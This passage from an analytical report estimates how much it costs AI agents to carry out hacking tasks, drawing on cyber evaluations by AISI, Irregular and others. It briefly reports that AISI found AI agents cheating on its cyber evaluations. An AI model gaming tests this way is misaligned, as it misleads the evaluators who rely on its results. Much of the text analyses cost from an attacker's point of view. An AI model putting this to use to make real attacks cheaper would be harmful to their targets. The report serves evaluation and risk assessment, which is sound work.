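*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, checked for this second effect on 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Newer models wrote fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, and the result was similar on only the tasks that every model could solve. Across all the paper's benchmarks, however, more of the progress came from solving new tasks and solving them more often than from using fewer tokens.

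The SCONE-bench token counts appear to end with Opus 4.5. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a new version with 12 exploits that became public after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to solve all 12, and its simulated thefts came to $35 million, about 75% more than the next model's. The paper reports money stolen but not tokens, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview needed more or fewer tokens per exploit.

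### From tokens to dollars

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the prices of input, cached input and output tokens by two thirds each, so the blended price also fell by two thirds if the mix of tokens stayed the same.

A successful exploit needed 29.8% as many tokens as before, at a third of the price per token, so its cost fell about tenfold in about six months. Lower prices and fewer tokens contributed about equally, by factors of 3 and 3.4. With the smaller figure for the reduction in tokens, 65.8%, the cost fell 8.8-fold.

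Anthropic cut prices only once and kept the same list prices from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, so any further savings within that range had to come from shorter runs or fewer failures. An attacker who moved from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, at twice the price, would have needed to use half as many tokens per exploit to pay the same.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can have as large an effect as several model generations. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source programs. The agents received the source code and the entry point for the test but no description of the flaw, and had two hours to construct an input that crashed the program. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but turning it into an exploit usually takes more work.

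Three of the agents (OpenCode, Cybench and EnIGMA) used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, used GPT-5.5, so its results reflect both a different scaffold and a different model.

OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. EnIGMA solved five for $21.06, or $4.21 per success, and Cybench solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Cybench's cost per success was 11.5 times OpenCode's because its runs cost 5.75 times as much on average and half as many succeeded.

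Each agent attempted each task only once, so the twofold difference in success rate is uncertain. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and five in ten with anything from 19% to 81%. The difference in average cost per run is large, but it is also based on only ten runs per agent.

Lu and Chen suspect that part of the difference comes from how the scaffolds handle a long history. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off old text, which can force the model to repeat an analysis. Cutting also loses much of the caching discount, which is especially large with V4 Pro. The study did not test this explanation separately.

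### Where the tokens went

Lu and Chen also tested each agent with four methods for saving tokens, one at a time. Including the runs without any of these methods, there were 200 runs, which made 32,924 requests to a model and used 777 million tokens, or about 24,000 per request. They sorted the requests by purpose, using rules they checked against human judgements.

Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%, for a total of 60.4%. The total is more reliable than the split, because an early version of the rules for sorting requests put the shares at 55.8% and 4.8%, and the researchers then moved about 3,000 requests from the first group to the second. The shares also include the history that the agent resends with each request, so they don't measure how much new reading or thinking the model did.

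In the 67 failed runs the order was reversed, with reasoning about the flaw accounting for 40% of the obstacles Lu and Chen identified and understanding the code for 28%. In 38 of these runs, they saw no sign that the agent had ever tested a candidate input and received a result. Cybench and EnIGMA each produced 17 of the 38. Such runs can use millions of tokens without giving the agent any evidence about whether its idea works.

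The four saving methods worked as follows:

- AgentDiet compresses the history with a second, cheaper model.
- Revelio analyses a file in advance and gives the agent a ranked list of suspected flaws.
- PAgent reports which parts of the program an input reached.
- CodeGraph builds an index of which functions call each other.

The table gives the cost per success, calculated from the total costs Lu and Chen report. The number of tasks solved out of ten is in brackets.

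| Scaffold and model | No method | AgentDiet | Revelio | PAgent | CodeGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | $2.68 (8) | $1.99 (8) | $2.48 (10) | $1.70 (10) | $2.23 (7) |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.86 (10) | $1.13 (10) | $1.01 (10) | $1.10 (10) | $1.12 (10) |
| Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $9.87 (5) | $7.03 (4) | $13.03 (2) | $2.54 (6) | $10.65 (4) |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.21 (5) | $6.31 (4) | $4.20 (5) | $7.74 (3) | $29.11 (2) |

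No method lowered the cost for all four agents, and every method raised it for OpenCode, which was already the cheapest agent. PAgent cut Cybench's cost per success by almost three quarters but nearly doubled EnIGMA's. With the same model, the cost per success ranged from $0.86 to $29.11, a 34-fold difference.

Lu and Chen compared 160 pairs of runs. In each pair, the same agent attempted the same task with a method in one run and without one in the other. In only 39 pairs, both runs succeeded and the method saved money. In 14 pairs only the run with the method succeeded, and in 21 only the run without it did.

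The most common problem, in 59 pairs, was that the method supplied unsuitable information. Revelio's list sometimes pointed to a different flaw, and CodeGraph's index sometimes returned fragments that the agent still had to look up in the source code. In another 38 pairs, the agent could not use the method or did not use what it returned. PAgent often fell into this group, because knowing which code an input reached doesn't help much when the agent has the wrong idea about the flaw.

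The methods also cost money to run. Revelio cut the cost of Codex's main model by 39%, but its own preparation raised the total to 15% above the original. With AgentDiet, Codex cost 26% less over the ten tasks, but 10% more on the seven it solved both with and without AgentDiet.

Lu and Chen then built their own tool, AVRI, which records how data entering the program could reach an unsafe operation, so that the agent doesn't have to work this out again. They tested it on 20 other tasks with Codex and with OpenCode, which now ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AVRI reduced the total cost by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without changing their success rates. The cost per success fell from $7.80 to $6.40 for Codex and from $0.22 to $0.17 for OpenCode. These savings are much smaller than the difference in cost between the two agents. With one run per task, the savings could also be partly luck.

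Published costs therefore apply to a model running in one particular scaffold. A comparison across generations should keep the scaffold the same, as SCONE-bench did, or some of the apparent progress may come from better tools. Attackers can often switch to a better scaffold without waiting for a new model, since programs such as OpenCode are available to anyone.

### Tokens and human working time

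Targets that would take a skilled person longer also tend to take an agent more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) examined 78 capture-the-flag tasks, using data from 11 models, and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, using data from 20. For each task, it took the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. This minimum rose with human time in both groups, and AISI concluded that the work a task requires sets a floor on token use, which using tokens more efficiently may lower but does not remove.

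Using the minimum has two side effects. Easy tasks have many successful runs, so their lowest token count is more likely to be unusually low, which makes the rise look steeper. Tasks that no agent solved within the limit (50 million tokens for the hacking tasks) are left out. These are probably the longest and need the most tokens, so omitting them makes the rise look flatter.

AISI describes the relationship between tokens and human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are hard to reconcile with the power law. An hour's work would need about 18 times as many tokens as a minute's with an exponent of 0.7 (60^0.7), and 60 times as many with an exponent of 1.0. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task would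 take between about 90,000 and 300,000, well short of millions.

One possible explanation is that the exponent applies to tokens instead of human time, so that human time grows as tokens raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Tokens would then grow as human time raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.43. The table compares the readings, assuming a 40-hour working week.

| | From a minute to an hour | From an hour to a week |
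|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 18 times | 13 times |
| Tokens grow as time^1.0 | 60 times | 40 times |
| Tokens grow as time^1.43 | 350 times | 190 times |
| AISI's round figures | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |

The reversed exponent is closer but still too low. Even the most generous reading of the round figures, 9,000 tokens for a minute and 1 billion for a week, gives an exponent of about 1.5.

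*Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, shows how much the direction of conversion between human time and tokens matters. It measured the limit of each model's ability in both human time and reasoning tokens, and found a slope of 0.85 for time against tokens. Ten times as many tokens corresponded to 7 times as much human time, but ten times as much human time corresponded to 15 times as many tokens, not 7.

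Scattered data make this worse, because a line fitted to predict tokens from time is not the reverse of one fitted to predict time from tokens. If time explains half the variation in tokens and the first line gives an exponent of 0.8, the second gives 0.625. Reversing the second line would give tokens an exponent of 1.6. AISI reports considerable scatter, so even if the underlying relationship is steep, the fitted exponent could be below 1 whichever variable is predicted from the other.

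Growth could also be faster than proportional, at least for shorter tasks, because an agent's total input grows with the square of the number of steps until the scaffold shortens the history. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the history with a summary once it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent in the earlier example reaches that length after about 60 steps, having read about 4 million tokens. After that, each step uses roughly the same number of tokens, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

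AISI's simulated 20-hour intrusion provides one check on the round figures. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per expert hour, which is consistent with AISI's figure of millions for an hour's work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens rather than billions.

If tokens grow in proportion to human time, an agent's cost stays a fixed fraction of a person's. AISI paid 85 cents per million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 30 million tokens cost about $26, which is about 2% of the $1,200 that 20 hours of an expert's time would cost at $60 an hour, before counting failed runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the fraction is roughly 3% for tasks that current frontier models complete half the time, and finds that it has not risen as models take on longer tasks. If tokens instead grow as human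 time to the power of 1.43, a task ten times as long would need 27 times as many tokens, and the agent's cost relative to a person's would rise 2.7-fold.

Human time is a much poorer guide to how many tokens a single task takes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' time estimates with the tokens that agents used on 500 software engineering tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The two findings are compatible because AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, and a trend that holds over a factor of a thousand can be almost invisible over a factor of ten.

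Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies little from run to run on the same task. An attacker who uses the same model and scaffold against many similar targets could therefore estimate the cost of a successful run from the first few successes, but would also need to know how often runs fail to estimate the total cost.

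## How often a single run succeeds

A new model can raise the average success rate on a set of hacking tasks by solving tasks that earlier models never solved, or by solving the same tasks more often. If runs cost the same as before, doubling the success rate on a task halves the average cost of a success. If the rate rises from zero to 2%, the average cost of a success, which previously had no upper limit, becomes 50 times the cost of a run. An attacker may still find that too expensive, but can now compare it with what the target is worth.

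Even if the price per run stays the same, an equal rise in average success rate can affect costs in different ways. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten averages 30%, and so does one that solves each of the ten in 30% of runs. If the first model's successor always solves six tasks, including the original three, those three cost as much as before and three more become solvable. If the second model's successor solves each task in 60% of runs, each success costs half as much on average.

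In Irregular's tests on ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If the whole gain came from greater reliability on the same scenarios, a success would cost less than half as much at the same price per run. But GPT-6 Astra also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, so its average on those nine was about 66%. Irregular does not say how many scenarios GPT-5.6 Sol solved, which makes it hard to separate gains in reliability from gains on newly solved scenarios.

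On FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real products, the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86 out of 226, mostly because new tasks became solvable. The gains did not strictly follow Irregular's predictions of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. These figures come from whichever scaffold did best, as Irregular explained when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

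### What counts as solving a task

Evaluators often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls this measure pass@k and describes it as the main statistic in AISI's tests of unreleased models. McFadyen and colleagues try to exclude lucky successes by counting a task as solved only if at least two of five runs succeed. The table gives the chance that a task meets each standard after five independent runs.

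| True success rate | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Irregular's cryptography task had a success rate of 1.7%, so it would almost never count as solved under the stricter rule, even though a success cost only $224. A small number of runs can also make a task look more reliable than it is. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and at that rate the cost per success, including failed runs, would be about twice the cost of a successful run.

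Faults in the test can also distort the success rate. AISI notes that software bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve, which makes the model look weaker. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A flag obtained by cheating makes the model look more reliable than it is, unless the evaluators notice.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency across generations

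McFadyen and colleagues separated the sources of progress task by task. Their main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models and five benchmarks outside security. For hacking, they reused AISI's results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), on 71 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models were told whether they had succeeded but received no hints about partial progress.

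They defined three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the median number of output tokens in a successful run on those same tasks.

For each benchmark, a fitted line relates each measure to the models' release dates, with an adjustment for how often other models solved the task. The dates are scaled so that the oldest model is at 0 and the newest is at 1. A coefficient gives the change along the fitted line from the oldest model's release date to the newest's, for a task of average difficulty. It is neither the change per model release nor the measured difference between those two models.

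On the hacking tasks, the coefficient for reach was +0.488, so the probability of a task being within reach rose by 48.8 percentage points in a year. The coefficient for reliability was +0.218, a rise of 21.8 points. The coefficient for efficiency was −0.599 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Since 10^−0.599 is about 0.25, successful runs needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens at the end of the year as at the start. The table converts the coefficients for all six benchmarks in the same way.

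| Benchmark | Reach, percentage points | Reliability, percentage points | Output tokens per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +63.1 | +60.5 | −32%* |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +18.8 | +22.3 | +7%* |
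| HealthBench (medical advice) | +9.7 | +0.9* | −49% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four, so McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress mainly to reach and reliability. Hacking is a partial exception, because all three improved and the saving in tokens was the largest in the study. The hacking data cover twelve months and the data for the other benchmarks cover ten, but two extra months are too few to explain the larger saving.

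On the 27 hacking tasks that were within reach of all ten models, the coefficient for efficiency was −0.396, so token use fell by about 60% instead of 75%. These were the easiest tasks, which at least half of the models solved on every run. This suggests that newer models save more on harder tasks. The paper's appendix cites another coefficient (+0.766) as evidence that they save more on easier ones, but that seems to be a mistake. The difficulty score is higher for easier tasks, so a positive coefficient implies larger savings on harder tasks.

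On the hacking tasks, greater reliability only modestly lowered an attacker's cost for tasks already within a model's reach. A task counts as within reach if the model succeeds in at least 40% of its runs, so perfect reliability could cut the cost by at most a factor of 2.5. A rise of 21.8 percentage points from a starting success rate of 70% would cut it by about a quarter. If the total cost had fallen in proportion to output tokens, greater efficiency would have cut it by three quarters.

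How much money efficiency saves is uncertain because most of an agent's cost comes from rereading its history, which output tokens do not measure. Fewer output tokens probably mean fewer steps and less rereading. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how many total tokens, including input, each model needed to start solving more than 5% of the tasks. Newer models tended to need fewer, but the rank correlation between that number and release date was only −0.36.

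The gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on harder tasks, where the cost per success had been highest or unbounded. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. This doesn't raise an attacker's costs as long as the older model is still available, because the attacker can use it for those tasks.

### The 80% time horizon

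AISI also condenses a model's success rates into one number, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model would complete 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run.

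At an 80% success rate, there is one failure for every four successes, so if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, failures add 25% to the cost of a success. At 50%, they double it. The 80% horizon therefore marks roughly how long a task can be before failures add much to an attacker's costs.

This assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model. A model that always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two also has an 80% success rate, but failures add nothing to the cost of the eight it solves, and retrying doesn't help with the other two. That pattern may be common. In the study of a small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, all eight runs of a task had the same outcome for almost three quarters of the tasks. A longer time horizon can therefore mean that a model solves more tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably.

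In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Results from two other groups give similar rates. By AISI's calculation, METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals to measure a 50% horizon for hacking. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and was about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

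AISI estimated in July 2026 that the strongest models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Across models released in the preceding year, the horizon also doubled about 1.6 times as fast at the higher limit.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the lower limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. These results are hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at the lower limit. Failures on shorter tasks and the July method, which may have limited extreme estimates, could each explain part of the difference. The suite can no longer show how long a task must be before the strongest models become unreliable.

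Harder tests suggest that progress has continued. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a new, hardened test network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that AISI said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow.

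### Four hundred runs against the same target

Most studies of AI attackers run each model one to ten times, too few to measure reliability on a single target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four models, with 100 runs each, against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The server ran three services, each with a simple known weakness, and a run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three. Every model had the same scaffold and instructions, and each run was limited to 25 steps. The models were older and smaller than those an attacker could use by late 2026.

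The first five rows of the table come from Erdem's counts. The last row divides each model's total steps by its number of full successes, which gives the expected number of steps, rather than dollars, per success. The step counts for GPT-4o mini are slightly too high because the log adds an extra entry at the end of many runs.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
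|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full successes in 100 runs | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Runs that exploited at least one service | 69 | 92 | 100 | 79 |
| Runs cut short by a provider outage | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs in which the agent stopped too early | 0 | 8 | 21 | 72 |
| Failed runs that hit the step limit | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Steps per full success | 18.6 | 19.0 | 42.9 | 47.4 |

The ranking depends on what the attacker needs. GPT-4o mini ranked third in full successes but exploited at least one service in every run, which may be enough for an attacker who only needs a way in. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model, usually failed by declaring the job finished after one or two services.

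Claude's 39 failures were caused by overloaded Anthropic servers, not by a lack of hacking ability. While Erdem was collecting the data, 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests (8%) returned an error. The scaffold did not retry after these errors, and from the third step on, an error ended the run. The 61 runs that the outage did not cut short all succeeded, including three that had met an error and recovered. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without errors, so its success rate on this target without outages was probably at least 94%.

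An earlier draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. Erdem corrected this after reading the logs, which contained no refusals from any of the four models when the instructions described the work as an authorised test. The error messages had arrived in about half a second, compared with two to five seconds for a normal reply. Such mistakes matter for cost estimates because a few lines of code can fix failures caused by a busy server, while refusals and lack of skill are harder to fix.

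The outage also had little effect on cost. Successful Claude runs took 16.1 steps on average. If the failed requests were free, Claude used 1,044 paid requests for its 61 successes, or 17.1 per success, about 6% more than the average successful run. The difference is small because most of the runs that the outage cut short ended after about three steps. Dividing the length of a successful run by the 61% success rate would give a large overestimate of 26 steps per success.

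Failures that reach the step limit are much more expensive. GPT-4o mini averaged 24 steps per run, and 49 of its 56 successful runs continued to the limit after exploiting all three services. A scaffold that detected success and stopped the run would have lowered the cost without any change to the model.

Some of the differences between the models came from the setup. Claude was mistakenly run with a setting that made its word choices more random than the other models'. The scaffold kept only about the last five exchanges for the three commercial models but the whole history for Qwen2.5-Coder. It also intervened when a model repeated itself or stayed too long on one service, so the results describe each model combined with this scaffold. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs, but with 30 the margin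 is about 18 points, so only large differences between models can be detected.

### How errors multiply over a chain of steps

A network intrusion is a chain of steps, and each one usually depends on the ones before it. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and any failure ends the run, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% increases the success rate of a ten-step chain from 35% to 60%. The same improvement helps proportionally more in longer chains. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated corporate intrusion, it raises the success rate from 3.4% to 19%.

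The cost changes less than the success rate because a run that fails early costs less than a complete one. If every step costs the same, then

steps per success = (1 − *p*^*n*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*n*)

For ten steps, this gives 18.7 steps per success when each step succeeds 90% of the time and 13.4 when each succeeds 95% of the time. The higher rate makes a run 72% more likely to succeed but lowers the cost per success by only 28%. In practice, later steps cost more because the agent rereads a longer history, so a late failure is more expensive than the formula assumes.

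If an agent can retry each failed step until it works, completing a chain of *n* steps, each with success probability *p*, takes *n* / *p* attempts at steps on average, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the chain. If the agent must restart from the beginning after each failure, the cost grows exponentially with the length.

| Length of chain | Success per step | Chain succeeds, no retries | Chain succeeds, one retry per step | Steps per success, restarting the chain | Steps per success, repeating failed steps |
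|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 35% | 90% | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 steps | 95% | 60% | 98% | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| 32 steps | 90% | 3.4% | 72% | 281 | 35.6 |
| 32 steps | 95% | 19% | 92% | 83 | 33.7 |

If an attack takes 32 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, an attacker who restarts after every failure pays for almost eight times as many steps as one who can repeat a failed step. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% cuts the first attacker's cost by about 70% and the second's by about 5%. Reducing mistakes therefore saves much less money when an agent recovers well from them.

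Retrying works only if the agent notices that something went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on their non-hacking benchmarks by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. On TerminalBench, where a model can run its work and see what happens, the gains were 12 and 8 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Hacking resembles TerminalBench in that the target usually responds to what the agent does. But an agent can still misread the response, as in the eight Gemini runs that ended because a first check wrongly suggested that Erdem's server was offline.

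For retries to help, each new attempt must also have a chance of success. If each step in a ten-step chain succeeds 90% of the time, but half of the failures would recur on every retry, unlimited retries would raise each step's success rate only to 95%. The whole chain would then succeed about 60% of the time instead of always. Some failures also do lasting damage, for example by crashing the service under attack.

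Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step intrusion in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step, counting any retries within a run. But the steps are not equally hard. According to AISI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall may mean either that the model lacks the skill for a particular step or that it can't sustain a long plan. Repeating the step only adds to the cost if the model lacks the skill, but a better scaffold or a fresh start might get it past that point if it has lost track of its plan.

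## How the spending limit changes the cost of a success

A run that doesn't succeed usually continues until it reaches a limit on tokens, steps or dollars. A higher limit lets more runs succeed but makes each failure more expensive, so the cost per success can rise or fall.

Irregular's two example tasks show how much the limit can matter. If the network task's figures come from one success in 24 runs, stopping every run at $7.15, the cost of the successful one, would have produced the same success for at most $172 instead of $965. But nobody could have known in advance to set the limit at $7.15, and the next success might have needed $30. The cryptography task had a much lower limit, and a failed run cost only a third more than a successful one, so stopping earlier could have saved little.

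### How success rises with the limit

AISI and Irregular tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on their private hacking tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. Both used software that shortened the agent's history to keep long runs going. Until then, extra budget had mostly made failed runs longer, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets and gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones did.

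AISI's success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as raising it from 2.5 to 5 million, but it allows ten times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs cost about $10 on average, compared with a maximum of nearly $60, so many probably ended well before the limit.

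McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on capture-the-flag tasks, and the success rates of all ten were still rising at 50 million tokens. On AISI's simulated corporate intrusion, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 lacked the skill to go further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. By contrast, on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the success rate.

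Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a higher one would have helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, but a much larger budget brought almost no further successes. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, though more checking does little for an agent with no workable idea.

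### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

The table shows 100 runs of one invented task, at a price of $1 per million tokens. No run succeeds within the first million tokens. After that, each doubling of the limit adds six successes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Runs stop when they succeed or reach the limit.

| Limit per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
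|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 0 | $100 | – | – |
| 2 million | 6 | $197 | $33 | $16 |
| 4 million | 12 | $378 | $31 | $30 |
| 8 million | 18 | $717 | $40 | $56 |
| 16 million | 24 | $1,346 | $56 | $105 |
| 32 million | 30 | $2,508 | $84 | $194 |

With a limit of 1 million tokens, the operator spends $100 and gets no successes. Doubling the limit costs another $97 and brings the first six. Every run has to get through the first million tokens before it can succeed, so a limit just above that wastes most of the money. The next doubling brings six more successes at $30 each, which lowers the average cost slightly from $33.

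Raising the limit from 4 to 8 million tokens adds successes at $56 each, which is above the average cost, so the average starts to rise. This adds the same number of successes as raising the limit from 2 to 4 million, but it means paying for 4 million more tokens instead of 2 million on each of the 88 unfinished runs, most of which will still fail.

The average cost per success is lowest at the spending limit where each extra success gained by raising the limit costs the same as the average success. A run is worth continuing as long as the next dollar spent on it is more likely to produce a success than a dollar spent on a fresh run. A fresh run with mean cost *c* and success rate *p* produces *p* / *c* successes per dollar.

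If success rises with the logarithm of the limit and successes are rare, the cost per success is lowest when the limit is about 2.7 times *L*₀, the smallest number of tokens at which any run succeeds. This is because almost every run uses its full limit *L*, so the cost per success is roughly proportional to *L* / ln(*L* / *L*₀), which is smallest when ln(*L* / *L*₀) = 1. In the example, the exact minimum is close to 3 million tokens, at about $30 per success. A steeper rise in success lowers this cost but hardly changes the limit at which it occurs.

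The shortcut applies to one task at a time. AISI's logarithmic curve is an average over many tasks, some of which no model solves cheaply. If one task needs at least 1 million tokens and another at least 20 million, the limits that minimize the cost per success are about 3 million and 54 million. An attacker who used the 3 million limit for both tasks would never solve the second.

AISI proposed finding the minimum by calculating the cost per success at several limits. Its results and Irregular's on difficult tasks both showed the expected fall and then rise in cost. Evaluators need only one set of long runs. For each lower limit, they count the successes and add up the spending across all runs up to that point. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. An agent that knows its budget is small might skip steps, which could help or hurt its performance.

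A minimum cost per success based on only a few successes is also likely to be too low, because the spending limit is chosen to fit the runs that happened to succeed. The $172 minimum in Irregular's network task is an extreme case. Evaluators could use half of the runs to choose the limit and the other half to calculate the cost, but this requires more successes than many tests produce.

A higher spending limit can show more of what a model can do, but it can also raise the cost of each success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At the lower limit, a success takes about 40 million tokens. At the higher limit, it takes at least 117 million, because the 70% of runs that fail use 50 million each if none stops early. The success rate rises sixfold, but each success takes roughly three to four times as many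 tokens.

An attacker with many similar targets would choose the lower limit. Someone who needs one particular target might pay for the higher one, especially if short runs never succeed against it. Irregular argues for basing the cutoff on what the relevant attackers can afford. This seems better than a fixed number of steps, since 1,000 steps can cost under $1 or nearly $100.

### One long run or several short ones

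An attacker with a fixed budget can pay for one long run or split the money among several shorter runs that each start over. Short runs cost less per step because the agent rereads less history, so the price of the earlier 200-step run with Claude Opus 5.5 would pay for six 60-step runs. But each run must be long enough to finish the attack. No model completed AISI's simulated 20-hour intrusion with less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 5 million tokens each would all have failed.

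McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs at the same total budget on their five non-security benchmarks. The table shows the approximate total budget at which ten runs began to do better, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one | Budget per short run |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 23,000 tokens | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 219,000 | 21,900 |
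| TerminalBench | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

On the last three benchmarks, where the agent works in a persistent environment as it does in hacking, splitting the budget into short runs helped only when each run had at least half a million tokens. At the largest budgets, ten runs solved 72% of TerminalBench tasks and one run solved 66%. The advantage of splitting shrank with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run on TerminalBench, as did three newer models on FrontierMath. The same may be true of hacking tasks, but this comparison did not include them.

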